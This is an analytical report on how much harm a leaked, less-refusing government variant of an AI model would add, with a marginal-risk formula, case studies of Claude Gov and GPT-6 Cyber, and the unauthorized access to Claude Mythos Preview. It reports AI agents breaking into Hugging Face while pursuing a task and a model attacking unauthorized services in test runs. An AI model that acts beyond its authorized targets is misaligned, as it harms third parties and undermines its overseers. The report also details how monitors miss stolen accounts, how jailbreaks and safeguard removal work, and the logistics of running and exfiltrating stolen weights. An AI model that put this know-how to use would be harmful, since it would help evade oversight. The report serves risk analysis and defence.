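# How Much Harm a Leaked Permissive Government AI Model Would Add

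## What a permissive government model is

A permissive government model is a variant of an AI model that a developer supplies to a government and sets or trains to refuse fewer requests than the public version. Several American AI companies now supply the U.S. military with special versions of their models, and Anthropic has said publicly that its version refuses less in some areas. A leak could give a criminal group or a hostile state a capable model with fewer limits on the help it gives. Attackers can already get that kind of help by tricking public models into answering requests they should decline, or by downloading models that are free to copy and stripping out the limits. How much harm a leak would add therefore depends on what the government variant offers beyond those alternatives, which in turn depends on which limits its developer loosened.

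### Weights, servers and safeguards

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or alter it by training it further. Most leading American developers keep their weights private and offer hosted models, which users can reach only through the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

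Safeguards are everything that limits misuse. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it tends to decline certain requests, and every copy of the model keeps that tendency. The other main safeguards run on the server. Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block some of them. Monitoring records or scores what users do so that someone can look for signs of misuse, and account bans shut out the users the developer catches. A thief who copied the weights of a hosted model, whether the public version or a government one, would not get any of the server-side safeguards.

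Developers also publish usage policies, contract terms that list forbidden uses. A policy gives the developer grounds to cut off a customer who violates it, but it does not itself prevent the forbidden uses.

People can get around these limits by jailbreaking a model or removing its safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. Safeguard removal means altering a model's weights, by further training (fine-tuning) or direct editing, so that it stops refusing. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspects perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible.

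### Claude Gov

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models only for U.S. national security customers, which agencies were already using. The models can run in top secret environments, according to an unnamed source in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. Anthropic said the models better understand intelligence documents, foreign languages and cybersecurity data, and "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

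Much more became public through a lawsuit. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge ruled largely in its favor on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an unusually detailed public account of Claude Gov's safeguards in a section of undisputed facts.

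The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. On the commercial version of Claude, real-time safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records risk scores for prompts but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see those scores or the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after deployment. The court described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

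Refusal training is therefore the only one of Anthropic's own safeguards on Claude Gov that can stop a request, and Anthropic has relaxed it. The agencies may well run their own filters, but the court did not describe any. It is unclear whether the Pentagon will keep using Claude Gov, since it remains free under the ruling to choose another supplier.

### OpenAI's arrangement, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government

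OpenAI describes a different setup for its own work on classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, says that OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, that the company would run and update the classifiers itself, and that it was not providing "guardrails off" models. It also says that other labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI was defending a deal it had struck just as a rival's talks collapsed, so some caution is in order, though the court's later description of Claude Gov's monitor partly supports the claim. In an internal memo, which the court summarized from a press report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

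ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government are more ordinary products. Both went live on 31 August 2026 on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, which had opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Both are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, which the Pentagon labels Impact Level 5. At launch ChatGPT Mil ran GPT-5.4 Terra, with GPT-5.6 Terra due to follow, according to a person familiar with OpenAI's work cited in DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon expects staff to use it for planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez). *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by the time of the launch, in a workforce of about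 3 million.

It is unknown whether either product refuses less than its public counterpart. The Department of War release on Grok for Government lists reasoning modes, workspaces and reusable "playbooks", but doesn't mention refusals. OpenAI's head of government business told DefenseScoop that, for ChatGPT Mil, the company was pairing powerful tools with "clear safeguards", a phrase too vague to show whether the model refuses less. A military label is therefore weak evidence that a model is permissive. There may also be a version of Grok for classified networks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer, had won a contract for such networks, but it was unclear which products the contract covered.

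### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most direct evidence that the Pentagon wanted a permissive model comes from The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (8 September 2026). The Intercept had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the military's contracts with AI companies, and obtained more than 400 pages on deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

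One of the documents, numbered P00003, was an expanded version of OpenAI's contract. Its deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate page, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the document looked like an earlier draft from the Department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the final agreement did not include it. The Intercept pointed out that it had asked only for final, executed contracts and that none of the released documents carried a draft marking.

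A Justice Department lawyer who represents the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss later said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

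OpenAI's denial itself concedes that the Department proposed the language, so the demand for such a model seems well established. Delivery is another matter. Bliss's statement covers only active contracts and leaves room for an earlier one that a later version replaced. OpenAI's denial is broader, and it is hard to square with the page from 6 February unless the text of P00003 changed before the signing. The next version of the contract, from 27 February, might have settled the question. It has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything under it. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which its article discloses.)

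Even if the clause was in force, an analyst could learn little from it about danger. The released text gives no number for "minimal" and does not describe the requests the Pentagon had in mind. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, read the phrase as probably meaning little or no safeguards. That is possible, but a refusal rate is the share of users' requests that a model declines. A model could answer nearly everything that logistics officers and targeting analysts ask and still decline to explain how to make a nerve agent.

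### Three kinds of loosening

A government might want a model to stop refusing several kinds of requests, and an attacker would value some of them far more than others.

**Classified documents.** A public model may refuse to work with a file that has secrecy markings, presumably because such a file in a public chat looks like a leak. Intelligence analysts handle these files routinely. Of the ways a government model is loosened, this one has the clearest public record because Anthropic announced it. Anthropic has not published how it changed the model, how far refusals fell, or whether the change affected other subjects.

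**Lawful military questions.** Soldiers ask about targets, weapons and enemy forces, and public models decline at least some of these questions. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. In a filing in the lawsuit that began with Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026), the company's lawyers wrote that Claude Gov is "less prone to refuse" requests about military operations and threat analysis. The filing, reproduced in the post *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, also mentions a custom fine-tuned version of Claude for classified networks, which suggests that at least some of the difference from the public model is in the weights. For OpenAI, the public evidence of this kind of loosening is the disputed clause.

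A leak could do the most damage by helping with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The public record on these is uneven, with a fair amount on cyberattacks. The court found that, as of January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's work allowed offensive cyber operations, whereas Anthropic's public policy bans exploiting cyber vulnerabilities. But a permission in a contract does not prove that anyone retrained the model to help. Anthropic's lawyers listed software projects for offensive cyber operations among Claude's defense uses in the filing, but they gave no measure of what Claude Gov will do that the public version will not.

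Anthropic has also loosened cyber safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals who qualify what the company calls "reduced blocking classifiers". On 30 November 2026 it extended the program to AWS GovCloud (US), a region of Amazon's cloud that can handle work under U.S. arms-export rules (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). Vetted public-sector teams can now apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most advanced cybersecurity model, for defense. With an earlier model in the program, a single analyst at the contractor Booz Allen reviewed eight production systems in twelve days, work that the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. The loosening Anthropic describes is in classifiers that run on the server, so it applies to the customer's account, and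 someone who stole a login might get the same access. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without any classifiers. Private firms can also qualify for the program, so this access could leak from them as well as from governments.

None of the public descriptions of Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil or Grok for Government mentions fewer refusals on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic stated that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but gave no results. The nearest case on record involves the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the U.S. public health agency. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The court did not describe the prompts or the fix. Some federal staff have lawful reasons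 to ask about dangerous materials, so a variant that answers them may exist, but the public evidence does not show one.

### Whether a government variant has leaked

The court's account of Claude Gov, The Intercept's reporting on the OpenAI contract and the coverage of the GenAI.mil launch mention no leak of a permissive government model. None of these was an investigation of leaks, and an agency that lost a model from a classified network would have good reasons to keep quiet. The absence of reports is therefore only modest evidence that no leak has happened, and any estimate of the harm has to be made without a known case.

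## How to define the harm a leak would add

A leak's marginal harm is the expected harm if the model leaks minus the expected harm if it doesn't. Because there is no known leak to study, an analyst has to imagine both cases. Crimes that would have happened anyway occur in both and cancel out, as does the government's own use of the model. This method comes from an earlier argument about open-weight models.

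### The six steps of a marginal-risk analysis

By early 2024, some researchers were warning that open-weight models would help people spread disinformation or make biological weapons, while others pointed out that much of the same information was already on the internet. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the dispute was so heated partly because the studies covered different parts of the problem and made different assumptions. They proposed estimating marginal risk, the risk open models add relative to closed models, older technology such as web search, or some other reference point.

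Their framework has six steps and borrows from threat modeling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. One of their examples was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they ranged from lone hackers to states.
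2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Hackers already had free tools for finding flaws, and an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the existing defenses. Companies layer their protections and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models for this purpose.
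5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt. They can run the same models on their own code, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they reached a very different conclusion about sexualized images of real people made without their consent. Users could tune open models to depict a specific person, many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims.

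The 2024 finding on vulnerability detection is now old. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is not an open-weight model, so this does not directly contradict the earlier finding. But it suggests that an estimate of marginal risk needs a date, since models and defenses keep changing.

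### What changes when a restricted model leaks

An open-weight release makes a model available to everyone at once. A leak might do the same if the thief posts the weights online, or it might give the model to a single intelligence service that keeps it secret. The number of attackers could differ enormously between these cases, so the first step must include specifying who ends up with the model.

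Anthropic made a judgment of this kind in a May 2025 note on chemical and biological threats, which appears in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, than from theft. That seems right if the thief keeps the model private, but less so if the thief publishes it.

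The baseline for a leaked government variant is also different, because it includes the public version of the same model and every open-weight model an attacker could download. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for baselines other than the status quo, such as a hosted release of the same model, but warned against assuming that hosted models are safe, since their safeguards also fail.

Defenders may be worse off after a leak than after an open release. When a developer publishes a model's weights, security teams know about it and can test the model themselves. After a quiet theft, they may not know about it, and they cannot test the variant. The developer and the government still have the original and could warn others if they notice the theft. As with an open release, nobody can recall copies of the weights.

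Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that their framework cannot determine whether to release a model, because it does not compare benefits with risks. That omission matters less for a leak, which has few public benefits. Benefits do matter for the earlier decision whether to supply the government at all, and anyone making that decision would also have to multiply the harm of a leak by the chance that one occurs.

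### The formula

The fourth step, the evidence of added risk, can be turned into a sum:

H = Σ N × (L − B) × D

H is the marginal harm. For each type of attacker and each task, N is the number of attempts during the exposure window, when the leaked model is ahead of anything else the attacker could use. L is the share of attempts that succeed with the leaked model, B is the share that succeed with the best alternative, and D is the average damage per success. Σ adds up the product over every pairing of attacker type and task.

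Splitting the sum this way matters because L − B can vary a great deal. A model might help a novice write working malicious code but do nothing for a state's best hackers, who could write it themselves. Some kinds of loosening would add almost nothing to the sum. For example, a variant that differs from the public model only in its willingness to read files with secrecy markings gives a ransomware gang no advantage. Damage also comes in different units, and separate totals for money and deaths are easier to defend than a single total that puts a price on a life.

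### Why the baseline is the best alternative

A leak helps a sensible attacker only to the extent that the leaked model works better than their best alternative. Comparing it only with the public model, which refuses, can overstate the added harm, because an attacker who gets a refusal can still use a jailbreak, an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards, or no AI at all. Averaging these alternatives would set the baseline too low, since the attacker can use the best one. If combining two tools works better than using either alone, the combination counts as one alternative.

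Take some invented numbers. Attackers make 1,000 attempts, and each success does $100,000 of damage. They succeed 12% of the time with the leaked model, 10% with a jailbroken public model, 9% with a stripped open-weight model, and 4% with no AI or with a model that refuses. The leak then adds:

1,000 × (0.12 − 0.10) × $100,000 = $2 million

Using the refusing model as the baseline would give $8 million, four times too much.

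"Best" has to mean best for that attacker. Jailbreaking can take skill and may get the attacker's account banned, and a large open-weight model needs expensive hardware. If only a few experts can carry out a jailbreak and nobody sells it, it doesn't belong in a novice's baseline. An analyst who assumes that every criminal has the best jailbreak in the research literature will underestimate the harm a leak would add.

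If the leaked model is worse than an attacker's old tools at some task, the formula should count the difference as zero rather than negative, because the attacker can still use the old tools. A leak may also lead to attempts that would not otherwise have happened, because new people try or because a gang can run more attacks at once. Those attempts count at the full success rate L, since without the leak they would have done no damage. In the example, 100 extra attempts would add 100 × 0.12 × $100,000, or $1.2 million. If the leaked model also makes each success more damaging, the formula needs separate values of D with and without the leak.

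### The creeping baseline

Suppose a developer releases a model slightly more dangerous than anything already available. Its marginal risk is small, but it becomes part of the baseline for the next release, which can be slightly more dangerous again. After enough rounds, the world might be much less safe even though each release added little risk.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines this problem. Its "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023, while its "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the problem "risk creep" and considers it unresolved. It also points out that fixed baselines could hold back a careful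 developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards.

The LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* makes a moral objection to judging models by their marginal risk. It argues that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but probably not for putting everyone's lives at risk. It also argues that the practice undermines cooperation, because developers should be agreeing not to build models with unacceptable risks.

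These are good objections to a developer who cites marginal risk as a reason to release a model. They are weaker against an estimate of what a leak would do. If criminals already have an equally good tool, the leak would add little, however bad it is that they have the tool. But the objections do rule out treating a low estimate as proof that the model is safe or as a reason to guard it less carefully. A leak can also raise the baseline. If a thief publishes one government variant, a later theft of a similar one will look almost harmless.

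A partial remedy is to report a second figure against a fixed baseline. Anthropic does something similar in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which compares a model's help with what a team could do "with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". In the invented example, a fixed baseline without AI gives $8 million. That is a reasonable measure of how much damage AI of this quality makes possible, but not of how much the leak adds.

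### Small increments and overlapping events

Small increments can also add up to large harm. Suppose five successive models each raise the success rate by two percentage points, taking it from 4% to 14% in total. With the same 1,000 attempts, each model adds $2 million in harm, and together they add $10 million. The formula gives the right total as long as someone adds up the steps, but each developer may assess only its own step, with nobody responsible for the total.

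Simple addition fails when damage does not rise in proportion to the number of attacks. Kapoor and colleagues warned that AI-generated child sexual abuse material might overwhelm the police. If defenders can handle only so many attacks, the additional attacks that push them past that limit do far more harm than their number suggests, so D has to rise with the total number of attacks.

Overlapping events cause a different problem. If a government variant leaks in the same week that another company releases an equally capable open-weight model, each adds almost nothing given the other, but the two together may add a great deal. An analyst should then estimate their combined harm, compared with a world in which neither happened, before estimating what the leak did on its own.

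### Whether the evidence is too thin

Much of the evidence needed for the formula does not exist. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They said the gaps did not make those studies wrong, but meant that the studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk. The studies also could not show that the risk was low.

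The gap is wider for leaked government models because outsiders cannot test a variant such as Claude Gov to find L. They can get a reasonable estimate of B by testing public and open-weight models, and they can use the public version with its safeguards defeated as a stand-in for the government variant. How closely the two match depends on what the government's own training data would add.

Rough evidence can still be useful, because L − B multiplies everything else. If the best alternative does about as well as the leaked model, the marginal harm from ordinary crime is close to zero, and analysts have little need for an exact count of attempted attacks.

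That shortcut fails for catastrophes. If a successful attack would kill a million people, raising the chance of success by one percentage point adds 10,000 expected deaths per attempt, and no existing test is likely to detect a difference that small. For attacks like these, a range with stated assumptions represents the uncertainty better than a single number. Kapoor and colleagues also admitted that their framework does not cover risks nobody has thought of, and the formula has the same gap.

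### What developers' safety frameworks say about rivals

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a framework for handling severe risks. All three frameworks let the company take account of what rivals have released, and they differ mainly in the conditions for doing so.

The simplest clause is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026). When a model becomes capable enough that misuse could cause severe harm, Google may still deploy it if the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. In judging that risk, Google considers, among other things, "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models". If similar models have few safeguards, the framework says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also judge the security of its weights adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. This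 second comparison may matter more for leaks, because matching the industry does little to prevent theft if the whole industry guards its weights poorly.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the main justification was a collective action problem, in which a company that slows down alone falls behind while the overall risk still depends on everyone else. Under the version in effect since 8 July, Anthropic may argue that its models' risks look lower when compared with "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

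If the company relies on that argument when the industry's overall risk is high, its risk report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in a decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The company also promises to say when a model poses "significant risks in absolute terms", even if its marginal contribution is small. This makes a gradual rise in the baseline risk easier to see but doesn't prevent it.

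OpenAI introduced its clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which states that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

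The wording may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to Astra on 1 September, and it is unclear whether a new version has replaced it.

If a developer uses one of these clauses to loosen its public model, B rises and the estimated harm of a leak falls, even though attackers are better equipped than before.

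## A leaked login, leaked weights and copied outputs compared

People use the word "leak" for very different events. An outsider might use someone else's account to reach the hosted model, a thief might copy the weights, or someone might save many of the model's answers and train a different model to imitate them, which is called distillation. The estimate depends heavily on the type of leak, mostly because the number of attempts and the length of the exposure window differ.

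| | Stolen login | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that remain | Everything the real user faced | Refusal training, until the thief removes it | Any refusals the new model learned to imitate |
| Can the owner withdraw access? | Yes, after noticing | No | Only to the original model |
| Who can use it | Whoever has the login | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware | Anyone with a copy of the new model |
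| How soon the owner might notice | Depends on who watches the account | At once if the thief publishes the weights, perhaps never otherwise | Perhaps during the collection of answers, which takes heavy use |

A government variant's lower refusal rate matters most when someone steals a login, because an intruder on a hosted model cannot retrain it and gets only the help it already gives. A thief with the weights can retrain the model to refuse less, and could do the same to a stolen copy of the public version. In that case, starting from the government variant saves the thief some work, but most of the added harm comes from how capable the model is.

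### The access to Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented case of outsiders reaching a restricted model involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 40 technology firms and other institutions access to the model for defensive work. The company did not plan to make this version generally available. According to Tech Brew (2026), a group of outsiders gained access to the model the same day.

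Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access two weeks later, on 21 April, citing documents and a person who feared reprisal. The Next Web reported that the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group's members belonged to a private Discord chat channel where people look for information about unreleased AI models.

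The group did not need to steal any weights. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was online, using what it knew of Anthropic's past practices. Some of that knowledge came from data hackers took from Mercor, an AI training startup, according to Fortune (2026).

The group used Mythos regularly but apparently not for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes harmless tasks such as building simple websites. A summary of the coverage, The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview*, says the members avoided hacking partly to escape detection. It also cites someone connected to the access as saying that the group could reach other unreleased models.

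Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group still had access when Bloomberg published, and VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had revoked the access. The exposure therefore lasted at least 14 days, and its full length is not public. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before reporters asked.

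If the group's account is right, its members attempted no cyberattacks, so their access added no harm from cyberattacks, however dangerous the model was. That was partly luck, because hobbyists who like to see unreleased models are among the least dangerous intruders a developer could face. Their fear of detection is more encouraging, because it suggests that monitoring can discourage misuse even when it fails to keep intruders out, though the evidence is a secondhand account of what the intruders said about themselves.

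The case is more worrying as evidence of how easily a leak could happen. Anthropic had chosen the model's users carefully, but the restriction failed on the first day through a contractor. Government models also depend on outside firms. The Pentagon, for example, accessed Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

A stolen password and the right web address would not be enough to reach Claude Gov, because governments keep classified networks apart from the public internet. The most likely intruder is someone who already has access to the network. But Anthropic could not see the intruder's prompts or shut the model down, so the agency or its cloud provider would have to notice and act. GenAI.mil has more than a million users, any of whom could lose control of an account, though the account might not give access to a permissive model.

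### GPT-6 Cyber and monitored access

A developer can loosen a model's restrictions for trusted users and still watch for misuse. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find security flaws in systems whose owners have given permission. OpenAI released it on 5 November 2026. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first because of concerns that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful if malicious users got access.

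OpenAI's models of this type have differed in what a thief would gain from them. When OpenAI introduced the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber, it wrote that the model was "primarily trained to be more permissive" and was not intended to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. An attacker with a stolen login would mainly have gained fewer refusals, since GPT-5.5 was already available.

GPT-6 Cyber may also be more capable than Astra, the model it came from. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. In an early research campaign, it found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated as high severity. But Irregular, an AI security lab, judged the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long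 tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests.

Several controls stand between an outsider and the permissive behavior:

- Customers must verify their identity, and since 1 September individual accounts in the program, called Daybreak, have needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in, as The Next Web reported.
- Requests through OpenAI's programming interface must come from approved networks by default.
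- Reduced refusals require a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Even then, according to OpenAI, the customer has to enable Daybreak for the request.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that automated systems continue to look for suspicious activity and that a customer who crosses certain thresholds can temporarily lose access. If the customer labels each of its users with a separate identifier, OpenAI may be able to suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organization may lose access. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not keep their prompts and answers.

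These controls would probably have stopped much of what happened with Mythos, because an outsider who guessed the model's address would also need to be on an approved network. A dishonest employee of an approved customer, or a hacker who had taken over one of the customer's computers, would be harder to stop.

Monitoring also has a weakness here, because a criminal using an approved customer's account might look much like the customer, who carries out simulated attacks for a living. OpenAI admits that it is still calibrating its systems and that they may flag legitimate work. The documentation gives no figure for how often they catch a stolen account.

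OpenAI also trained the model to attack only the targets a researcher has authorized. In July, AI agents in the company's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. To test the training, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that were deliberately easy to break into. Without any safety instructions, the model attacked one of those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations when the model was given the instructions.

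That is a large improvement in keeping the model within its authorized targets. The result is less informative about theft, because an honest researcher set the targets in the test. A thief could claim that a hospital's network is an authorized target, and these results don't show how often the model would accept that claim.

Claude Gov's monitor, by contrast, cannot block anything. The Pentagon has an obvious reason to keep its prompts from a private company, but it could do so and still have some monitoring. In September Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). A similar system for a classified network would have to run inside the network and report to someone with clearance. An agency could arrange that, and it would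 shorten the time a thief could use a stolen login, though it would not help with stolen weights.

### Who could run stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights of a leading model still has to run them, and few people own a computer that can. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, roughly estimated the cost of running such a model.

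Lambert started from model size, measured in parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. He estimated that models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had 3 to 5 trillion parameters, and that the largest open-weight models of the time, which came from Chinese labs, had about 1 trillion. Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus. Lambert guessed that this was partly because Mythos was larger, perhaps twice the size, and partly because it ran less efficiently. He estimated that running a model with 8 trillion parameters would take on the order of 100 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and cost about $10,000 a day, and that the model might still be slow.

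He warned readers not to take these figures as ground truth, and Anthropic has not confirmed the size. But the figures are consistent with each other. If each parameter takes up one byte, 8 trillion parameters fill 8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 100 of them hold exactly 8 terabytes, which leaves no memory for running the model. The price comes to a little over $4 per chip per hour. A model at the lower end of Lambert's range, with 3 trillion parameters, would need about 38 chips just to hold it and cost perhaps $4,000 a day. Many government variants may be closer to that size than to the size of Mythos.

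Lambert, writing about a future open-weight release, concluded that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it. He thought the release would give powerful attackers better tools but would not be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". The same limit applies if the model is stolen.

There are three replies, and each lowers the barrier without removing it. First, attackers can rent computing power instead of buying 100 chips, and a gang that wants the model for a single week would pay about $70,000. Renting leaves a trail, since cloud companies take payment and may check who their customers are. A state can avoid this by using its own data centers, and $3.65 million a year is a small expense for an intelligence service.

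Attackers can also compress the model by storing each parameter with less precision. At half a byte each, 8 trillion parameters take up 4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of about 50 H100s and halves the cost. The model may lose some ability, and attackers would have to test whether it got worse at the tasks they care about. Lambert asked whether Mythos would fit on a single rack of newer hardware, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips. That rack has roughly 13 terabytes of fast memory, so an 8-terabyte model would fit without further compression.

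Finally, several groups can share one copy. Ten gangs splitting the bill would each pay $1,000 a day, or one gang could run the model and sell access to the rest. But every extra user might reveal the arrangement. The public learned about the Mythos access because someone told a reporter.

The daily cost matters because a criminal has to earn it back. The invented attackers from earlier succeed two percentage points more often with the leaked model and do $100,000 of damage with each success, so the leak adds an average of $2,000 of damage per attempt. A gang that kept all of that as income would need five attempts a day to cover Lambert's $10,000, and one that kept half would need ten. If ten gangs shared a compressed model and each kept half, each would need only one attempt every two days. These figures assume that a gang's next-best tool is nearly free. A small advantage might therefore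 not be worth the hardware to most criminals, whereas a spy agency that wants one particular secret does not need to make a profit.

### What a thief would still lack

Besides the weights and chips, Lambert lists two requirements for a finished product. One is software that runs the model efficiently across many chips. The other is a harness, the set of tools that lets the model run commands, read files, and keep track of a task over many steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is an example. Lambert expected that Mythos had its own innovations here, unknown to outsiders.

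The harness could matter a lot for a cyberattack. Without one, the model can only produce text, so the attacker has to try each command and paste back the result. Attackers could connect the stolen model to a harness built for another model, but it might do worse with unfamiliar tools if its developer trained it to use particular ones. An analyst who takes the success rate L from the developer's tests, where the model had its full set of tools, may overestimate what a thief could do in the first weeks.

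The disadvantage will probably shrink over time, because a skilled team can build new tools and use the stolen model to help write them. A thief inside the developer or its cloud partner might take the surrounding software along with the weights. A novice who downloads the weights from a public website is much less likely to replace the missing tools, so their absence widens the gap between expert and amateur attackers.

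The chance of noticing a theft depends partly on the size of the file. Copying 8 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes almost 18 hours, and a security team watching for unusual traffic might catch it. An insider who leaves with a few hard drives would avoid the network. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI has introduced stricter isolation and encrypts the saved copies of the weights, which makes a stolen file useless without the key. But encryption mainly protects copies in storage, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run them.

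If the owner doesn't notice the copying as it happens, it may not get another chance to detect the theft. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to hide the theft, both to protect its source and to keep rivals from getting the model.

### Distillation

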